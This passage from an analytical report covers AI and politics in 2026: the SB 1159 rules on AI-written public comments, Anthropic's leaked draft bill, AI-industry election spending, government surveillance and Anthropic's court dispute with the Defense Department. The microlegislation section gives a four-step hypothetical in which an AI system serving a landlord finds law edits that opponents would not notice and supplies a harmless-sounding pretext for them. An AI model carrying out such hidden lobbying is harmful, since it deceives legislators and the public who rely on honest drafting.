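California's legislature responded by passing SB 1159. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records final votes of 74 to 0 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate, and the governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems don't count as "persons" or "members of the public" in the state's laws on public records, open meetings and rule-making. The law also forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as they don't send far more than an ordinary person would.

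The office of Senator Christopher Cabaldon, who wrote the law, presented it as a defence against "special interest groups armed with expensive bot armies". But it might not have covered the case that prompted it. If CiviClick really didn't use AI, the ban wouldn't apply to its messages, and prosecutors would have to rely on older laws against fraud or identity theft. Companies still count as persons, so they can keep hiring firms to collect messages from real people. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an official analysis of the bill, noted that no agency had been treating AI systems as people, which made the bill's effect unclear.

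The law will also be hard to enforce. It lets agencies use the detection tools that California requires large AI developers to provide. The committee says these tools recognise audio, images and video made by the developer's own systems, but most public comments are text. A campaign could also write its comments with an open-weight model on its own computers.

Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill for a different reason. They feared that officials without clear criteria would dismiss genuine comments as the work of AI, or would question residents to find out. California lets people comment at local meetings without giving their real names, and some might stay silent if they expected to be questioned.

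Agencies can check that a person sent or approved each message instead of judging its text. The air district is considering a secure comment portal and human verification for every submission. Asking people to confirm a message before the agency counts it should work better than asking months later, when only 5 of 172 answered. But some genuine commenters would give up, especially those short of time or worried about a data leak. Experts quoted in Planning Magazine suggest lighter checks, such as letting people comment anonymously once the agency has verified them, or asking for a ZIP code, though that wouldn't stop a firm that already has the addresses of half a million residents.

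Because verification doesn't reveal who organised a campaign, an agency could require any firm that submits messages in bulk to name its client and keep proof that each person agreed. The rule would apply whether or not the firm used AI, and officials wouldn't have to question individual residents. A dishonest client could hide behind a front group, as the Russian operators did with their research centre in Latin America, but the firm would then risk punishment for a false statement.

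Officials can also measure public opinion better with a random survey than by counting letters. Even if all 20,000 messages were genuine, they came from about one in 850 of the district's residents, and those residents weren't a random sample. A random survey of 1,000 people would estimate public opinion to within about three percentage points, and no campaign could add names to it. Comments would still be useful for their content. If a homeowner explains that an electric heater would require $5,000 of rewiring, the board can check that claim whether or not a chatbot helped her write it.

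### Small changes in legal text

Unlike a flood of letters to an agency, a lobbyist's change to a few words in a bill may attract no attention. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2023), in *How AI could write our laws*, discuss "microlegislation", the political scientist Amy McKay's term for small changes to legal text that serve a narrow interest. McKay examined hundreds of amendments to the US health care bill of 2009 and found cases where lobbyists' comments became amendments. Lobbyists did this long before they had language models, but Sanders and Schneier argue that AI could help them do much more of it.

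Suppose a city plans to cap rents in buildings "first occupied" before 2000. If the draft said "last renovated" instead, a landlord could escape the cap by renovating. An AI system working for him could find such changes in four steps:

1. Generate many small edits to the draft.
2. Use his records to estimate how much each edit would earn him.
3. Discard the edits that opponents would probably notice.
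4. Suggest a councillor who might introduce one of the rest, and a harmless-sounding reason for it.

Each edit is worth roughly:

expected gain = chance of adoption × benefit if adopted

An exemption that let a landlord charge $50 a month more for each of 2,000 flats would earn him $1.2 million a year, so even a 1% chance of getting it would be worth $12,000 a year. At Fable 5.2's price, checking 1,000 possible edits against a hundred-page bill would cost about $600, while a lawyer who spent an hour on each edit would need half a year.

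The second step, predicting how much an edit will earn the landlord, is the hardest to automate because it depends on how courts will interpret the edit and how tenants and other landlords will respond. A model can easily generate such predictions, but a wrong one could leave the landlord worse off.

There is little public evidence that lobbyists use AI to write microlegislation, but this is only weak evidence that they don't, because a successful case would be difficult to trace. Legislatures can, however, pass a law without knowing that AI wrote it. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously approved an ordinance about stolen water meters before learning that ChatGPT had written it. The councillor who proposed it, Ramiro Rosário, had kept this from his colleagues. The ordinance protected residents from having to pay for replacement meters, so it wasn't a favour to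 a narrow interest.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Companies also write entire bills. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Press reports on the bill don't mention any use of AI to write it, but Anthropic was proposing rules for its own industry, and it knows far more about its models than legislators do.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the bill's main provisions. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other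 agency could suspend one. AI companies could pay the independent evaluators who checked their models, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The bill would override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluation and override many state laws on frontier AI. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that Anthropic's draft didn't require evaluators to be licensed and let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The Commerce Department couldn't have set standards for evaluators later,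 so stronger rules would have needed a new act of Congress.

One short passage could affect whether a court blocks a model. Before doing so, the court would have to consider the harm that the order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noticed that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge might consider that harm anyway, but the company's lawyers could argue that Congress had listed only the harm of blocking. Hashim also praised parts of the draft, including provisions on company security and on models that escape control, which he considered better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

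Anthropic defended parts of its draft bill and agreed to change others. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's published proposals in the form of a bill, and that the thresholds for damage and deaths came from California law. He promised to revise the passage on state laws so that states could, for example, set standards for evaluators. He also argued that courts should guard against abuse of the power to halt a model, but accepted that the standard of proof must not be so high that the government never uses that power.

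Mowshowitz answered that the government must be able to take down a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes can't be undone. In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he hadn't read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He also called the language on state laws too broad.

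Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department earlier in the year gave it a real reason to want courts involved. The same provisions would also protect its business, and readers can't tell from the text alone which reason mattered more. Within four days of the leak, critics had found the weak points and the company had promised changes. That speed depended on the leak, the company's fame and a rival bill for comparison, all of which would probably be missing for a two-word amendment to a city's rent law.

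### Whether small groups and legislatures gain as much

For about 60 cents, a tenants' group can look for that amendment by giving a frontier model the rent bill and asking who would benefit from each change. A city council with a single lawyer could do the same with every bill it considers. This helps the defenders a great deal, because few of them were able to read everything before. But they can only check text they have seen, and a model's warning is little use if the amendment appears an hour before the vote. They also have to look for every interest that might gain, whereas the landlord's system looks for changes that help one client.

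AI also weakens the free-riding problem. A customer with only $10 a year at stake might spend two minutes checking a comment that her AI assistant has written. The Assembly committee notes that AI already helps people prepare comments and testimony, and may be especially useful to people with disabilities. The First Amendment Coalition said that reporters and researchers can use AI to request records from many agencies at once, and feared that SB 1159 would discourage them.

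Hannah and Paul George, two residents of Kent, built a British service called Objector after spending hundreds of hours on the planning process to oppose the conversion of a nearby building into a mosque. The service scans a planning application, ranks the grounds for objection, and writes letters and speeches. It gives an ordinary household some of the help that a developer gets from a planning consultant.

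More participation doesn't necessarily make decisions fairer. Neighbours who oppose a new block of flats know that it affects them, while the people who might have lived there usually don't. Experts have warned that automated objections could overwhelm British planning offices. Officials with too many letters to read may rely more on people they already know, many of them lobbyists. Making letters easier to write could then make personal contacts more valuable, and AI doesn't give a tenants' group those contacts.

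Tenants would gain more from AI if councils published the final text of every bill several days before the vote, with a record of who supplied each amendment. Councils would also benefit from their own models and staff to check what lobbyists give them, because a councillor who doesn't understand an amendment from landlords may otherwise have to ask the landlords to explain it.

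## Election spending by the AI industry in 2026

Besides lobbying lawmakers, AI companies and their investors spent heavily to influence who won the US midterm elections of November 2026. Their advantage came from money and didn't depend on using AI, so an oil company could have bought the same advertisements. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) compares the effort to earlier ones by the oil, drug and cryptocurrency industries. The elections tested whether wealth from AI can buy political outcomes.

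AI companies, executives and investors have donated more than $180 million to political groups linked to the industry, according to the Campaign Legal Center. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. That is less than 1% of the at least $11 billion spent on political advertising, but the groups could concentrate it on a few races.

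### The main groups

Super PACs must spend their money independently of the candidates they support. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. It supports light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) used federal filings to identify $125 million in contributions to the network from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's two founders.

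Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and is led by a former Democratic congressman and a former Republican one. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that the group's nonprofit arm announced in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million, and that Anthropic had given it $40 million by August. The contest between the two networks was therefore partly a fight within the AI industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for other work frees more of the other donors' money for campaigns.

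Meta concentrated on the states, which have led on AI regulation in recent years. Its committees planned to spend $65 million on state candidates, and it joined Google in a $10 million committee for California's legislature. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, was the biggest donor. He contributed more than $400 million, five times what the AI super PACs spent on congressional races, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026).

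Most of the two networks' advertisements did not discuss AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also praised or criticised President Trump depending on the audience. Voters couldn't tell from these advertisements what the donors wanted from Congress.

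Voters could look up the donors in federal filings, but these may not show where all the money went. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, reports that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, an AI safety law that the governor signed in December 2025. He was also running for Congress in a Manhattan district where the Democratic primary in June would effectively decide the election. Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would try to defeat him, and made clear that other politicians who regulated AI could face the same opposition.

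It spent about $8 million against him. In response, groups that favour strict AI rules spent more than $18 million supporting him, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Estimates of Public First's share range from $12 million to $15 million. By Sledge's count, the two networks together spent $21.3 million on this race, 42% of their primary spending.

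Bores finished a close second out of five candidates. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also supports a moratorium on building data centres, which Bores does not support. Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress, but the seat went to someone who may be worse for the industry. Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had just hired to lead its strategy work, wrote that it wouldn't be crazy to argue that the group should have backed Bores.

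Neither side could easily claim that its spending had worked, since Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by more than two to one and he still lost. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that favours regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash lifted him to "within a few thousand votes" of a seat (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). The backlash may well have helped him, but so may the $18 million of advertising in his favour. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, thought the pro-regulation side was making excuses for a defeat.

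The attack was also meant to frighten other politicians, but that seems to have failed because they saw that a candidate the industry attacks can attract even more money in support. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the network was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way.

### The November results

News reports often combine the AI industry's spending with that of the cryptocurrency industry, which used similar methods and had more money. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side these industries backed lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. These totals are weak evidence about AI money because more than $64 million was crypto money spent on one race, the Ohio Senate election,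 which the Democrat Sherrod Brown won.

AI groups had spent money in nine of the twelve races. White's figures for them are as follows.

| Race | Group | Spending | Purpose | Candidate's result in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | $4.1 million | For Graham (Republican) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $1.0 million | For Rogers (Republican) | Lost |
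| Colorado 8th District | You Can Push Back | $977,000 | For Rutinel (Democrat), in primary | Won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First | $600,000 | Against Evans (Republican) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First | $960,000 | For Marques (Republican), in primary | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 | For Collins (Republican) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance | $612,000 | Against Buckhout (Republican) | Lost |
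| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future | $509,000 | For Buckhout (Republican), in primary | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | $263,000 | For Ricketts (Republican), in primary | Won |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $171,000 | For Hinson (Republican) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $81,000 | For Marshall (Republican) | Lost |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group. Guardrails Alliance, whose backers include union members and OpenAI employees, wants stronger regulation. You Can Push Back also focuses on AI regulation, but a crypto billionaire funds it, so AI and crypto spending are not entirely separate. Stan puts the spending in South Carolina higher, at $4.8 million.

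Eight of the nine Republicans in the table lost, and it made little difference which side of the AI debate had supported them. Public First's candidate in Alabama and Leading the Future's candidate in South Carolina both lost. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, writes that the pro-safety groups "won big", but in these races they did best when they opposed Republicans.

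There were also few real tests of the spending's influence. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. White's tallies cover only federal elections, so they leave out the state races where Meta planned to spend its $65 million.

### Why success rates mislead

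A group can build an impressive record by supporting candidates who would have won without its help. If it backs 80 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 20 who each have a 50% chance, it should expect 86 winners even if its money has no effect.

A spokesman for Fairshake, the largest crypto network, similarly claimed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) sorted the races by how close they were expected to be and found that Fairshake had won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had gone to support losing candidates.

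White's tracker, which publishes the *Election results* behind these tallies, counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or as only leaning towards one party. In primaries, again with AI and crypto money combined, the groups got the result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats (91%), but only 72% of the money was on the winning side because they spent much more per seat where they lost.

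White thinks the groups spend money in safe seats to reward loyalty as well as to improve their win rates. A congresswoman who was certain of re-election may still be more willing to meet the people who paid for $500,000 of friendly advertising.

### Why defeats don't prove that money is powerless

Groups that want to change election results spend most where the result is in doubt, and sometimes where their candidate is behind. If $4 million lifts a candidate from 46% of the vote to 48%, she still loses, so the money looks wasted in a tally of wins and losses even though it gained her two points.

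Republicans also had a very bad year, losing at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to Associated Press figures in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Democrats won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932, and the $81,000 that an AI group spent there is very unlikely to have decided the result. A fairer test would compare Republicans backed by AI money with Republicans in similar seats who weren't.

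Gioino (2026), in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, lists other defeats for the wealthy, including the losses of Musk's chosen candidate in Texas and of two billionaires who ran for office themselves, Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson. But a proposed wealth tax in California was behind in the count, so the evening's results did not all go against the wealthy.

Money can also influence Congress without changing who gets elected. With $100 million, a network could run about twelve campaigns as large as the one against Bores. It can't attack all 435 members of the House, but any of them might be a target, and some may quietly drop a bill to avoid the risk, an effect that wouldn't show up in election results. The Campaign Legal Center argues that super PAC money affects who runs for office and how officials vote, as well as who wins.

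A threat like this works only while politicians believe it. Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns of that size, though its donors could easily replace the money. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s* reported during the primary that Abdul El-Sayed, who proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, said he wasn't afraid of retaliation from AI companies. He later won Michigan's Senate seat.

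### Public hostility to data centres

Voters could oppose the industry more directly through 41 ballot measures on data centres, and they voted against data centres in 40 of them. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter and that Perry, Ohio, put conditions on large data centre companies that seek tax breaks.

These votes are better evidence of public opinion on AI than the races for Congress, because each was on a single subject. But they probably took place mainly where opposition was already strong, so they may exaggerate national hostility. A Gallup poll found that 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area.

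Olson's theory helps explain why residents organised so well, since a data centre has fairly few neighbours and each has a lot to lose.

Candidates noticed the public's anger, and Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres, and Brown called his opponent in Ohio "the face of data centers", according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), a summary of a column by the journalist Casey Newton. In South Carolina, the Democrat called Leading the Future's candidate "Data Center Darline".

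But few people chose a candidate mainly because of AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a national poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, compared with 22% for the economy. In another poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem. Hashim, Irwin and Ford conclude that AI added to wider worries about jobs, corruption and electricity bills. A small group of committed voters can still matter in a close race, which is what Public First's Brad Carson was counting on.

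### What analysts expect from the new Congress

Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong law on frontier models in early 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful ones. That would go further than the FRONTIER Act, the bill that critics had preferred to Anthropic's draft. Trahan (2026), one of the act's sponsors, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed such rules and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. She has an interest in reading the election results that way, and the polls suggest that most voters were focused on other issues.

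*How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) notes that the president can veto any bill. The day after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a bill anyway, partly because AI companies will want to avoid upsetting the new Congress.

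Democrats will control the committees in both chambers of Congress, and with them the power to issue subpoenas, according to *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026). They could therefore open investigations without the president's signature and force companies to reveal what they know about their unreleased models. This would make it easier for the public to learn what the powerful are doing, even if no law passes.

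How much the industry will have to change is less certain. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in US data centre capacity. The analysts Revell cites still expect heavy spending on AI in 2027, and Newton notes that companies can build in other states or countries. He also recalls that after the 2016 election many people expected Congress to regulate social media, but it never passed a significant law.

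AI companies can keep lobbying whoever won. Political scientist David Primo said in ABC News' *The AI industry is all in for the 2026 midterms* (2026) that they have good reason to, because a system of regulation is very hard to change once it is established.

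## How governments use AI to monitor people and enforce decisions

AI companies have to persuade lawmakers or outspend their opponents, but a government can also fine people, stop their benefits or arrest them. To do any of this, it has to know what they are doing, and until recently it had to pay other people to find out.

### What it used to cost to watch people

Before AI, a city could record video from 1,000 street cameras, but people had to watch it. If one officer can follow ten screens, watching every camera around the clock takes 100 officers on duty at any time, or about 420 on the payroll. A city that can't afford them will mostly look at its recordings after a crime.

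An official who spends 30 seconds reading each of a million messages needs more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. At Fable 5.2's price, an AI model could read a million messages of 100 tokens each for $800 and write a verdict of a few words on each for another $200. Officials also have to judge what they find, and some might refuse an order or warn a journalist. Replacing them with AI would weaken that safeguard.

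The cost of surveillance protected people even where the law didn't. If police may follow anyone in a public place but can only afford to follow 50 people, they have to choose the 50 they suspect most. Once software can follow everyone, police can do far more surveillance under the same law, although no legislature has voted for the increase.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

It is hard to measure whether such surveillance works, because police buy the technology where they expect trouble. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) worked around this problem in *AI-tocracy* using Chinese records. They matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020 with government purchases from 2013 to 2019. Police and other public security agencies signed 28,023 contracts with companies that make facial-recognition AI. Under one contract, a city police department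 in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

The researchers first checked whether unrest led to purchases. They compared each prefecture (an administrative area below a province) with itself over time:

purchases next quarter = b × unrest this quarter + effects of place, date and local conditions

An increase of one standard deviation in unrest was followed by an estimated increase of about 0.20 standard deviations in police contracts the next quarter. Going by the averages in the paper, 18 more incidents in a quarter would mean roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next, compared with a usual 1.7. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back, so the police seem to have been reacting to events.

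Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at unrest they could predict from the weather, which local officials don't control. Thunder, for example, can affect whether people gather on a day when protests are breaking out elsewhere in China. Starting with 18 weather measurements, they used a statistical procedure to select the combinations that best predicted unrest. Unrest predicted this way was also followed by more purchases, and the estimate of b rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

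The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. Those that had bought more facial-recognition AI later hired fewer police and had a larger share of their staff in skilled desk jobs, as one would expect if software were taking over some of the monitoring.

Beraja and colleagues also used weather to test whether the systems reduced later protest. In an invented example, two cities have the same weather, which would normally lead to ten incidents in each. If the city with more police AI has only seven, that suggests the technology suppressed the other three. Comparing places across the country in this way, they found that the same weather led to less unrest where police had built up more facial-recognition AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so local wealth or a general enthusiasm for technology probably doesn't explain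 the result.

The estimate may include the effect of the cameras and desk staff that came with the software. It also relies on news reports from a country that censors its media. The researchers argue that the authorities generally haven't censored news of local unrest, and their results on purchases were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. Even so, a fall in reported protests could mean either that people were less angry or that they were more afraid to protest.

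The companies that supplied the police benefited as well. Two years after its first contract with a public security agency in an area of high unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these products were for shops and other commercial customers. The companies also became roughly three times as likely to start exporting, though exports were rare; the researchers found only 176 export deals among 7,837 companies. Government contracts bring in money and can give a company access to police data, both of which help it improve its products. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that companies without such contracts fell behind as a result.

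This creates a loop in which unrest leads to purchases, the purchases improve the technology, and better technology makes the next protest easier to prevent. The researchers don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression. They also note that public money can drive innovation in democracies, as US military research funding did with the internet.

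Countries that import the tools may not see the same effect on protest, because they also need cameras, a database of faces and police who can act on a match without much interference from judges. Where protest is legal and courts are independent, a match alone is not grounds for arrest, though some people may stay at home if they expect the police to record their names. The study covers a period before today's language models, so it does not show what happens when a government can read everyone's messages as well as recognise their faces.

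### Automated enforcement in democracies

Democracies let people challenge official decisions, but this is hard when nobody explains how software reached them. One example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple automation rather than AI to recover welfare payments between 2015 and 2019. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while unemployed. The government would then tell them to repay benefits they had been entitled to, and leave them to prove the mistake.

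The scheme sent such demands to hundreds of thousands of people. In 2019 legal aid lawyers took a test case to the Federal Court, where the government conceded that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. It later repaid the money, and a royal commission investigated who was responsible. Australia's institutions corrected the error, but this took about four years, and in that time the software could produce new debts much faster than lawyers could contest them.

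Police software can also make errors on a large scale. If a facial-recognition system wrongly matches one face in a million, a search against 30 million faces, the number in the Heilongjiang contract, will return about 30 innocent people. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after software matched a blurry security image to his driving licence photo. He was innocent and sued. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed that officers would no longer arrest people based on a match alone.

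Williams could contest the match because he found out about it, but people may never discover that software chose them for investigation. In April 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement ordered ImmigrationOS from the software company Palantir for about $30 million, to help select people for deportation and track departures. An immigration judge can decide whether a person may stay, but that decision won't usually reveal why the agency picked that person over others. An auditor with access to every case could look for patterns in whom the agency picked and measure how often the software was wrong.

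### How Anthropic and the Defense Department fell out

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department was partly about whether a company can use a contract to limit government surveillance. US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the company had relaxed many of its rules for the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War), allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI carries out attacks with little or no human supervision.

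Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit and couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do. The department had accepted both limits when it gave the company a security clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department began asking to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions, but not these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

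On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said he would otherwise label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March the government formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

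The department mainly argued that it couldn't depend on a supplier that might restrict its technology during a war. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could change Claude's safeguards and that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the one in January to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company didn't object to Claude's use there.

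### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The courts reached opposite results.

| | Older procurement law (section 3252) | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Who can pose a risk | An adversary | Any person |
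| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, 2–1 |
| Effect | Designation struck down | Designation remains in force |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The government's behaviour didn't fit its stated fear of sabotage either. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memo, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

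Lin left the department free to choose another supplier. But she struck down the designation under the older law and, as Reuters reports, blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

In April, the D.C. Circuit had shown the department more deference, refusing to suspend the other designation while the case continued. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, the majority held that a company can pose a supply chain risk under the 2018 law even if it has no bad motive. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the department needs new versions, so the company could limit what the software does for the military. The majority also found that the department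 had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at deliberate, deceptive interference, such as sabotage, and thought it did not cover a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words point to other kinds of threat. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the government could now use the law to coerce suppliers.

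On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but the wider bans remain blocked.

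### Whether a company's refusal is a check or a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and said such decisions should not belong to "unelected tech executives". The objection is serious because Americans can vote out a president but not Amodei. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to the two limits. If so, executives would have been ruling on individual operations. But Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any part in military decisions beyond its usage policy.

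A refusal to sell amounts to a veto only if the buyer has no other supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and the department soon had its deal with OpenAI. The refusal caused the government delay and extra work but probably didn't reduce its capability much. If one company were years ahead, the same refusal could determine what the military could do, and the public would have no way to overrule it.

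Anthropic's refusal was also a weak check on surveillance because the government could buy from other companies. It would have been a stronger check if those companies, or their staff, had taken the same position. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but only in a personal capacity.

Without the dispute, few people would have known that the government wanted to remove these limits. The lawsuits also revealed internal emails and the four-page memo that contained the government's entire justification. Anthropic could afford to sue in two courts at once, which a person whose benefits stop because of a software error usually can't.

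Future suppliers may be less willing to refuse. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. A company facing that risk might agree to terms it considers dangerous, and the public might never hear about them.

The phrase "all lawful uses" protects people only as far as the law does. Suppose an agency may legally buy the location records of a million phones but has only enough analysts to study a few hundred. If it uses a model to analyze all of them, it puts a million people under surveillance without breaking the law. The two lawsuits were about the penalties on Anthropic and didn't settle how much surveillance of this kind the government may carry out. Congress could set a limit by statute, which, unlike a clause in one company's contract, would bind every agency whichever model it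 used.

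## Whether a more knowledgeable public is harder to influence

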